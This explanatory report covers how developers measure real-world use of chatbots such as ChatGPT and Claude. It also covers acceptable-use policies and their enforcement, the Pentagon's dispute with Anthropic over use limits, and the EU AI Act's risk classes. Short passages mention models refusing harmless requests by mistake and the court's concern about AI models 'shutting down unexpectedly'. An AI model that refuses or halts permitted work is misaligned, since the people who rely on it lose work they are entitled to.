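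Deployers can also try to limit a model's outputs, which avoids having to describe its inputs. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that puts a mathematical upper bound on the chance of an off-topic output, even when a user is trying to provoke one. This would suit a company that mainly fears embarrassment, such as an airline whose chatbot might start giving legal advice. It would help the pharmacy less, because advice to take a dangerous dose would still be on topic.

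## What people actually use general-purpose models for

The developer of a general-purpose model can learn what people use it for, and how often, only after releasing it. Car makers have much of this information before launch. For example, they can use decades of weather records to find out how often it rains hard in a city, which is part of what ISO calls the target operational domain. Chatbot developers had no such records, and as late as 2024 there was very little public data on how people used chatbots. Since then, several companies have studied their own conversation logs and published the results.

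### ChatGPT's logs

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers consumer use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which had the logs. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, they randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, which seems to confuse messages with conversations.

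Five classifiers, which are language models working from written instructions, sorted the messages by topic, purpose and other attributes, without anyone reading them. For example, the instructions in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of public chats, have the model read a user's message and the ones before it, then output 1 if the message is probably part of someone's job and 0 if not. A request to rewrite an HR complaint is the example for 1, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is the example for 0. A nurse in a skin clinic might well ask the second question at work, and the classifier could not detect that.

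By mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, roughly one in ten of the world's adults. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that they sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, which works out to about 25 per user per week. Harvard Gazette (2025) puts the daily figure at 2.6 billion and attributes nearly half of the messages to adults aged 18 to 25.

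Orland (2025) reports in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 72 percent a year later. The largest topics were practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice (28.3 percent), writing (28.1 percent) and looking for information (21.3 percent). Only 4.2 percent of messages were about programming.

Such labels are more reliable for some kinds of message than for others. A separate 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, tested a classifier that sorts messages by whether the user is asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or simply expressing something. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Precision for "expressing" was 0.35, meaning that only about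 35 of every 100 messages the classifier put in that class belonged there. Chatterji and colleagues studied different conversations, but emotional talk is probably hard to label in their data too.

### Clio and the Economic Index

OpenAI's method needs a list of categories in advance, so an unexpected use ends up under the nearest heading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to avoid this. A language model briefly summarizes each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. An embedding model and the standard k-means algorithm group similar summaries into clusters, and a language model reads samples from each cluster and gives it a title. The system also sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones. To protect privacy, it discards clusters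 with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 percent of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. But artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and accuracy on broad headings is weak evidence that the method can find a small, unusual group.

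In a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, the system found people interpreting dreams, modelling traffic flow, and running tabletop role-playing games with Claude as the game master. Few people writing an operating domain for Claude would have thought to include that last use. Anthropic also ran the system after it launched Claude's ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, because its staff did not expect to foresee every way this could go wrong. The system also helps Anthropic find accounts that break its rules.

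Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and uses it for a regular publication, the Anthropic Economic Index. Earlier editions sampled conversations from a single week. For the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that the mix of uses changed with the hour, the day of the week and the date. Personal use made up about 35 percent of chats on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, when people asked more about medical matters and investments and more often wanted emotional support. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at six in the evening as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

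A company that tested its model only on weekday traffic would therefore give medical questions too little weight. A one-week sample from February would miss the tax peak, even though a mistake in a tax return can be expensive.

The June edition also records what people get from conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). But chats are becoming a poorer guide to use as people hand longer jobs to AI agents. The median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary Claude app, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. A single prompt reveals much less about what the user wanted than 13 rounds that include the user's corrections and complaints.

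### What the samples leave out

Chatterji and colleagues studied the consumer product. They left out minors, OpenAI's Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, and requests that other companies' software sends through the programming interface. Their study doesn't cover, for example, a hospital that pays for an enterprise account or a pharmacy app built on the interface. Tamkin and colleagues likewise left out Claude's business customers.

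The Economic Index now includes the interface, but only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it excludes customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot Chat for businesses, fills part of the gap. Its classifier can output "unclear" as well as "work" or "personal", and it can use up to three of the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's figures for work and non-work have no "unclear" class, so the shares from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

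Nobody has logs for models that people download and run on their own computers, so those users are the hardest to learn about.

Before the companies published their studies, outside researchers relied on public collections of chats such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Trust No Bot* (2024) describes WildChat as a million conversations with OpenAI's models, collected with the users' consent. Tamkin and colleagues ran their system on both collections and found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS users often tested what the models could do. These people knew they were contributing to a public dataset or trying out a demonstration, so they were unlikely to be typical.

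WildChat can be unreliable even for testing research questions. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. The groups saw only categories and percentages, not the chats, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic (Anthropic, 2026). Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each attempt would have needed another privacy review.

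The studies also differ on what people do. Programming accounts for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, while computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations in Claude's app in February 2026. If coursework is counted with personal use, 54 percent of Claude conversations were unrelated to a job, compared with 72 percent of ChatGPT messages. Some of the difference may come from the categories and from the dates, which are more than half a year apart. Most of it probably reflects the customers, since Claude is popular with programmers. Both results can be right, because a target domain is specific to a product and the people who choose it, not shared by all general-purpose models. The results are more alike at a coarse level. Deming, the Harvard economist who worked on the ChatGPT paper, compared the published studies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that the same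 seven work activities dominate in nearly every occupation.

### Counting messages and counting people

A topic's share of use can change greatly depending on whether a study counts messages, conversations or people. Suppose 20 people each ask a chatbot one question about the weather, and another person sends it 40 messages about a divorce in one conversation. The divorce accounts for 67 percent of the messages (40 of 60) but only 5 percent of the conversations and 5 percent of the people (1 of 21 in each case). Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, Tamkin and colleagues counted conversations, and surveys count people.

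Companionship shows the problem most clearly. In the ChatGPT study, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 82 percent had used it to look something up (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

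Both figures could be true of the same group. If 100 people each sent 25 messages a week, the ChatGPT average, 1.9 percent of their 2,500 messages would be about 48. If 33 of them sent all 48, each would send only one or two a week. Someone who talks to a chatbot once a week about a quarrel with a friend could truthfully call it a companion, but would account for very few of the messages in the logs.

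Gallup included 15- to 17-year-olds, whom the ChatGPT study left out, and published its results more than a year after the ChatGPT data ended. It also asked about AI in general, so its figure can include companionship apps, which the ChatGPT data does not cover. The two can also label the same conversation differently. If a lonely student spends an evening discussing films with ChatGPT, a classifier may file the messages under information or recommendations, although the student would call it companionship. Gallup's respondents decided for themselves what counted as a companion, and in most countries more of them gave the relationship a medium rating than a high or a low one.

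Other surveys have produced similar numbers. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27 percent of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social use of AI. Gallup's figure is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, although all three surveys rely on respondents' own idea of what counts as such a relationship.

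For safety, the number of people who use a model for some purpose is often more useful than the number of messages. If a chatbot slowly encourages someone to withdraw from friends, the harm builds up over months, and a random sample of single messages will not reveal it. Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but it could not tell whether the loneliness came first. Chat logs alone couldn't settle that either, because they don't record how people feel when they aren't typing.

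Surveys have their own gaps. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Only 12 percent were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for other things, such as writing. Similarly, data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of research sessions on Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but scientists in a survey gave more importance to having ideas and gathering data.

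### The long tail

Even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a large number of messages. The table shows each published share multiplied by 17.5 billion messages a week, plus an invented use that is too rare to appear on any published list.

| Use | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 4.95 billion |
| Writing | 28.1% | 4.92 billion |
| Looking for information | 21.3% | 3.73 billion |
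| Computer programming | 4.2% | 735 million |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 333 million |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% | 70 million |
| Invented example | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 17,500 |

Suppose the last row is parents asking how much of a painkiller to give a small child. If one in a million messages were of this kind, parents would send 2,500 of them a day. If the model gave a wrong dose 1 percent of the time, that would be 175 wrong answers a week. The real share of such messages is unknown and may be far higher.

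The ChatGPT study's sample of 1.58 million messages would be expected to contain 1.58 of these messages, and the chance of it containing none is e<sup>−1.58</sup>, or about one in five. Finding none would not prove that the use doesn't exist. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something never occurs in *n* random trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Here that is 1.9 in a million, which still allows about 33,000 messages a week.

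Anthropic's method would also miss the painkiller question, but because it drops clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on the system's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, this would exclude any use rarer than one in 20,000. On traffic the size of ChatGPT's, a use just below that frequency could account for up to 875,000 messages a week. Anthropic turns off the minimum when it searches for abuse, but the published lists leave out the clusters that fall below it.

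A bigger sample would help, and it would not cost much. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a run on a hundred million would cost about $49,000. That sample would contain about a hundred questions about children's painkillers. But somebody would first have to think of looking for them, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would also flag about 100,000 others, which somebody would have to sort through.

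A use can also be common among people but missing from the published lists. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 32.3% of U.S. Respondents Ages 18 to 29 Used AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 995 Americans, 32.3 percent of those aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about substances, and 48.2 percent of respondents of all ages who had done so did it at least monthly. If the second figure also holds for the young, about one young adult in six asks AI about substances at least monthly. If each of them sent one such message a month and otherwise used chatbots as much as the average ChatGPT user, the topic would make up only about one message in 700.

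### How quickly the mix changes

Successive measurements show large shifts in use within a year or less. The ChatGPT figures come from eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), which summarises the study by Chatterji and colleagues. For Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with its data from November 2025.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, over one year to mid-2025 | | |
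| Looking for information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | over 7% |
| Claude's app, November 2025 to February 2026 | | |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Ten most common work tasks | 24% | 19% |

Such a shift can make a model less reliable in use even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a model fails on 8 percent of requests for information, 3 percent of technical questions, 10 percent of image requests and 2 percent of everything else. These rates are invented, but the share of each type of request comes from ChatGPT's usage. The overall failure rate would be 3.1 percent with the earlier mix and 4.1 percent with the later one, almost a third higher. A safety case that relied on the 3.1 percent figure would be out of date within a year.

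Some of the changes have ordinary causes. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and part of the rise in personal use to casual users who signed up around February. The growth in images followed OpenAI's addition of a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. On Anthropic's programming interface, automated sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share in three months, as did automated work monitoring markets and proposing trades. A mistake in an email may annoy the recipient, whereas a mistaken trade can lose money before anyone notices.

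Companies also change how they measure use, which makes drift harder to see. The June edition's weekday and weekend figures average about 39 percent personal use over a whole week, down from 42 percent in February. But the June figure includes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, so it isn't clear whether people's habits changed or only the pool of conversations.

One finding in the March edition suggests that the range of uses is stable. Almost every work task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample, so the list of tasks had barely grown, although their shares had changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list comes from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up existing jobs. If someone invented a new use for Claude, the classifier would assign it to the closest existing task.

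### Tests, limits and next year's uses

A developer can use these numbers to decide what to test first. If it spread 10,000 tests in proportion to ChatGPT's traffic, 2,830 would go to practical guidance, 190 to relationships and none to children's painkillers. So it has to weigh frequency against severity, as Khlaaf does in her hazard ratings, and give rare but dangerous questions far more tests than their share of traffic. Usage data can also show that something assumed to be rare is common. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) for themselves. The Stanford group found that people delegated such work in more than half of the Claude conversations it studied, most often when they wanted legal or financial guidance.

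Usage counts don't show where a developer should set the limits on a model's use, just as counting the lorries on a bridge doesn't show how much weight it can bear. Usage logs give the developer of a general-purpose model a partial picture of its target domain, but the developer has no written domain to compare that picture with. If the developer learned that 17,500 parents a week ask about painkillers, it would still have to decide whether its model should answer them.

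The logs also record a new use only after it has begun. Anthropic, for example, could not study how people asked Claude to operate their computers until they had started doing so. It expects the problem to get harder, because AI systems may increasingly interact with one another in ways that neither people nor simple classifiers can follow.

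## Acceptable-use policies

A developer that learns of most uses only after release can still forbid some of them beforehand. Most well-known AI companies do this in an acceptable-use policy, which lists uses that are prohibited or allowed only under certain conditions, and which customers accept as part of their contract. For most general-purpose models, this policy is the closest equivalent to a published statement of limits.

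Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for Claude is a detailed example. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026 and applies to people who use Claude's apps, businesses that build products on the model, and the customers of those products.

### Three layers and an insurer's chatbot

Anthropic divides its rules into three layers. The Universal Usage Standards are prohibitions that apply to everyone, in 15 sections on subjects such as weapons, fraud, surveillance and children's safety. For instance, nobody may use Claude for "the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure", even if a person checks the output.

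Anthropic's High-risk Use Case Requirements set conditions on using Claude for advice and decisions in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing and insurance. "A qualified person must meaningfully review" each recommendation, with the authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it. The company using Claude must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

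The Additional Use Case Guidelines apply even when the stakes are low. They cover products for children, AI agents and public chatbots, whose operators "must disclose to users that they are interacting with AI rather than a human".

Suppose a home insurer builds a claims chatbot on Claude. The rules change from one moment of the conversation to the next:

| What happens | What Anthropic requires |
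|---|---|
| A customer opens the chat | A notice that this is an AI |
| She asks what "excess" means | Nothing more, since this is general information |
| The chatbot recommends rejecting her £4,000 claim for water damage | A qualified reviewer, and the insurer must tell her that AI was involved |
| It recommends paying the full £4,000 | No reviewer, where the law allows this |
| It recommends paying £3,000 | A reviewer, because the amount is reduced |
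| The insurer has Claude watch her social media for signs of fraud, without her consent | The insurer may not do this at all |

The rule is harder to apply if her policy has an excess of £250, which the chatbot might subtract before paying £3,750. Anthropic requires a reviewer for reduced amounts but exempts applying a fixed formula where the model exercises no judgement. The insurer would probably rely on the exemption. Its case would be weaker if the chatbot had also decided that a burst pipe, not a slow leak, caused the damage. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its rules on police use, which its 2025 *Usage policy update* rewrote because the exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses the company allowed.

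Anthropic also can't see whether the review takes place. It receives the text that the insurer's software sends to Claude, but it doesn't see what the staff do with the reply. An employee who approves 300 rejections a day without reading them is in breach of the policy, but Anthropic couldn't tell from the traffic.

The medical area includes recommending a dose, so the policy nearly provides the statement an investigator of the pharmacy app would need. If the app told a parent how much painkiller to give and no pharmacist had checked the answer, the investigator could say the pharmacy had broken a condition of use. The policy works less well for a parent who asks Claude directly, because she is both the user it binds and the person it protects, and no professional checks the answer before she sees it.

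Anthropic's rules come closest to defining an operating domain when Claude controls machinery without a person approving each action. They require limits on things like speed, force, temperature or operating area, which the equipment or a separate controller must enforce whatever the model outputs. Someone qualified must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. A warehouse that puts Claude in charge of a robot arm therefore needs conditions that an instrument can check and a fallback for when those conditions aren't met. Anthropic lets the warehouse set the numbers because it knows how heavy the arm is and who passes near it.

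### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) provides the first broad baseline for measuring later changes. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic's policy prohibited the most, at 69, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates prohibited six.

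Developers agreed on less than one might expect. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, child sexual abuse material in 21, medical advice in eight and weapons in seven. A gap doesn't mean that a developer allowed the use, because all 30 also prohibited illegal content in general. The differences were large even between the best-known companies:

| Explicit restriction, April 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 2) |
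|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political campaigning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Eating disorders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Legal and financial advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a separate policy that covered all of its models. Meta put its restrictions in the licence for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download.

Cloud companies that sell several developers' models have to deal with these differences. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the 127 uses. He found little evidence that such companies had built the tools to enforce each developer's rules separately.

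Anthropic's high-risk rules have become more specific. The June 2024 version of its *Usage Policy* covered seven broad categories, such as software "affecting healthcare decisions". The current version names acts, such as adjusting a medication or ranking job applicants. An assessor can tell more easily whether a product ranks applicants than whether it affects employment.

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares Anthropic's new policy with the September 2025 version. Anthropic dropped its ban on targeting voters by their personal profiles, stopped treating automatically published news as high-risk, and added a section on deceptive campaigns. The new policy also lets Anthropic act when it suspects a breach, while the earlier version referred to learning of one.

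Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes these changes to new capabilities, customer feedback and misuse the company had seen. State media and commercial firms, for example, had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, but the rules were scattered, so the new section mostly makes an existing limit easier to find. The update took 35 days to take effect, whereas officials in California can close an area to driverless cars within minutes.

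### Exclusions without a tested remainder

ISO's format for driving domains includes statements of both what a car can handle and what it has to avoid. An acceptable-use policy consists almost entirely of exclusions and conditions, and customers may do anything else that is lawful.

The difference between an acceptable-use policy and an operating domain matters most for uses that nobody anticipated. Suppose a hospital has Claude translate discharge instructions into Tigrinya. Anthropic's high-risk requirements don't apply to helping a patient understand advice a doctor has already given, so the hospital can do this without a reviewer, whether or not anyone has measured how well Claude translates medical Tigrinya. If Claude had an operating domain that listed the languages with enough test evidence, this use would be outside it until someone had run the tests.

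Exclusions reveal just as little about what a model does badly. For example, Anthropic forbids customers to train other AI models on Claude's output without permission, even though it would probably be very good for that.

An operating domain also contains a claim that can be false. The imaginary robotaxi may drive at up to 90 km/h in moderate rain, and if it skids at 80, the manufacturer was wrong about the car. If Claude misinforms the insurer's customer about flood cover, nothing in the Usage Policy is shown to be wrong, because Anthropic only warns there that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases".

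Developers usually describe how their models perform in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and sets out its intended uses. The rules that bind customers contain no such claims about performance. Microsoft's card for its model Phi-2, which Klyman includes in his study, recommends three prompt formats and rules out using the model for production tasks without evaluating it first. That is a small step towards an operating domain, but model cards aren't contracts, and Microsoft released Phi-2 under a licence with no restrictions on use, so nobody has to follow the advice.

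Developers train models to refuse requests that a policy prohibits, then test whether they do. For Claude 3, Anthropic also measured how often the model refused harmless requests by mistake. But the list of prohibitions gives no guidance on testing the permitted uses. Similarly, a car maker with only a list of exclusions could check that its robotaxi stays off unpaved roads, but the list would give it no reason to test the car on wet freeways.

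### What the enforcement figures show

Klyman found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Anthropic has become more open since then. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under the EU's law on online platforms, describes using both automatic detection and user reports. To detect child sexual abuse material, Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known images.

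Anthropic reported 613 pieces of child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 5,005 in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). By then it was also using classifiers, which can catch images that aren't yet in any database, so part of the rise may come from better detection.

The company also counts the accounts it bans, and some of those users appeal:

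| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The series starts with figures Anthropic (2025) published that February. The total of 11.4 million comes from Anthropic (2026). The appeal figures for the same months come from 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures.

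The number of bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, but that doesn't mean misuse did. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its Usage Policy, for breaking its terms of service, and for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, and it doesn't publish a breakdown. One person can also open many accounts, so a wave of automated sign-ups by resellers could add more bans to the total than everyone seeking help to build a bomb.

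凤凰网 takes the low success rate of appeals as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one. The figures can't show whether this is true. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because someone with a legitimate account has more reason to appeal than someone running many fake ones. But the share of appeals that succeeded tripled in 2026, which suggests that the larger number of bans came with more errors.

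*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates how often requests in ordinary conversations break the company's election rules. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations using the system it had used to study everyday uses of Claude. Requests that broke the rules made up about 0.002 percent, or roughly five conversations if that is a share of the whole sample. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

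Violations look much more common when measured by revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing to go public. The two figures cover different rules and customers, so they don't contradict each other, but the second shows that enforcement costs Anthropic sales. A developer that enforces its own policy has to turn away paying customers, while the California DMV loses no revenue when it removes freeways from Waymo's operational design domain.

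A single account can also do more harm than thousands of others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one subscriber used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic believes he was a consultant working with the country's state intelligence service. The Usage Policy forbids this kind of surveillance but did not prevent it.

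Enforcement also does not cover every route to the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet those people.

Automatic detection is hardest where a rule depends on the user's purpose, which can't be measured directly the way rainfall can. Anthropic forbids compiling a dossier on someone to harass them, but not for journalism. A reporter and a stalker could both ask Claude to find everything a man has posted under an old username.

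### Downloaded weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights has no accounts to ban and often no traffic to monitor. Klyman found that developers who released weights prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those who didn't. He suggests that this is partly because standard licences contain long lists of prohibitions, and partly because adding a prohibition places little burden on a developer that can't enforce it.

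It is also uncertain whether a developer could enforce the restrictions in court, because a licence for weights is normally a copyright licence and copyright may not protect a trained model at all. Someone who passes the model on has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and according to one legal analysis that Klyman cites, the developer can't sue that user either. This situation is common, since more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence.

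The restrictions still have some effect. Companies with legal departments will mostly comply because even a lawsuit with a doubtful outcome is a risk, and most individuals don't want to make malware. The licence also protects the developer. Users of Llama 2 agreed to cover Meta's losses if a third party brought a claim over their use of the model, a term that might make a bank hesitate but wouldn't deter a fraudster.

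Other developers release models under Apache 2.0, an ordinary software licence that allows any use. Klyman's examples include Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and xAI's Grok-1.

### The Pentagon's objection

A powerful, lawful customer can also contest a use limit openly. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

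These two limits are much narrower than the public rules, which bar anyone from using Claude to design a weapon or run targeting software. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, so it could concede a good deal. The dispute was over the limits it would not give up.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates one designation to 27 February 2026, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) dates the one under appeal to March. President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation under appeal has alone cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

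Anthropic went to court over both designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them because the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. The majority found "ample support" for the designation and rejected the claim of retaliation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges clearly took different views of the government's motives.

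The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, referred to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

The court's worry about the fallback is reasonable. A robotaxi can leave its domain safely because a parked car is usually harmless. But a system that directs a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have no harmless state to return to, and stopping could be the worst thing it does. Its makers would have to design a way to hand control to the crew, which a contract clause can't provide.

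Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance would hold however well Claude did the job, but its objection to autonomous weapons is a claim about performance, which tests could support or refute. Anthropic could have made the weapons limit part of an operating domain, for example by publishing how often Claude mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one at different distances and in different light. The Pentagon might still have accepted the error rate, just as an army can knowingly run a radar beyond its rated hours. But it would then have been overriding a limit based on measurements, and a court would have had more to examine than Anthropic's opinion of its own product.

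## Classes of use in the EU AI Act

Anthropic writes its own usage policy and can change it at a few weeks' notice. European Union lawmakers have written classes of use into the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the main rules for high-risk uses and adding a prohibition.

The Act covers AI systems, such as a chat assistant or a program that sorts job applications, and the models inside them. It regulates systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025).

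### How the Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. A system can be high-risk in two ways, and the rules for each start on different dates.

| Class | What puts a system in it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of nine practices, such as social scoring or reading emotions at work | Eight since 2 February 2025; the ninth, on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
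| High-risk under Annex III | A use on a list covering eight areas, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk under Annex I | The system is a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | The system talks with people or generates content | Since 2 August 2026; older generators had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
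| Everything else | None of the above, as with a spam filter | No specific rules |

The classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews applicants could be high-risk and also have to tell them it is a machine. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the July amendments did not postpone this disclosure duty.

A system's class usually depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". A provider is a company that develops a system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. The intended use is whatever the provider states in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation, so classification starts with reading these documents rather than testing the system.

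The definition allows something like an operating domain. A provider could state that its program ranks English-language applications for warehouse jobs, up to 500 at a time. But a company selling a general assistant will normally write that the assistant helps with everyday work, which covers nearly everything.

### A separate track for models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to classify, so lawmakers gave these models their own rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's definition, quoted in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024), refers to a model that "displays significant generality" but does not specify how much generality is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore judge this by training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model.

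According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the threshold for a general-purpose AI model is 10²³ calculations in training, and the model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would take a little over three years to reach that threshold, and a hundred such chips would take about 12 days.

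Article 51 of the Act sets a second threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk that could affect the whole EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider then has to evaluate the model, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

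Training compute is a practical measure for a law because a company can calculate it before releasing a model. But the number is the same whether people use the model to draft a will or to ask about a child's painkiller. It roughly indicates how capable the model may be, but not which tasks it does badly.

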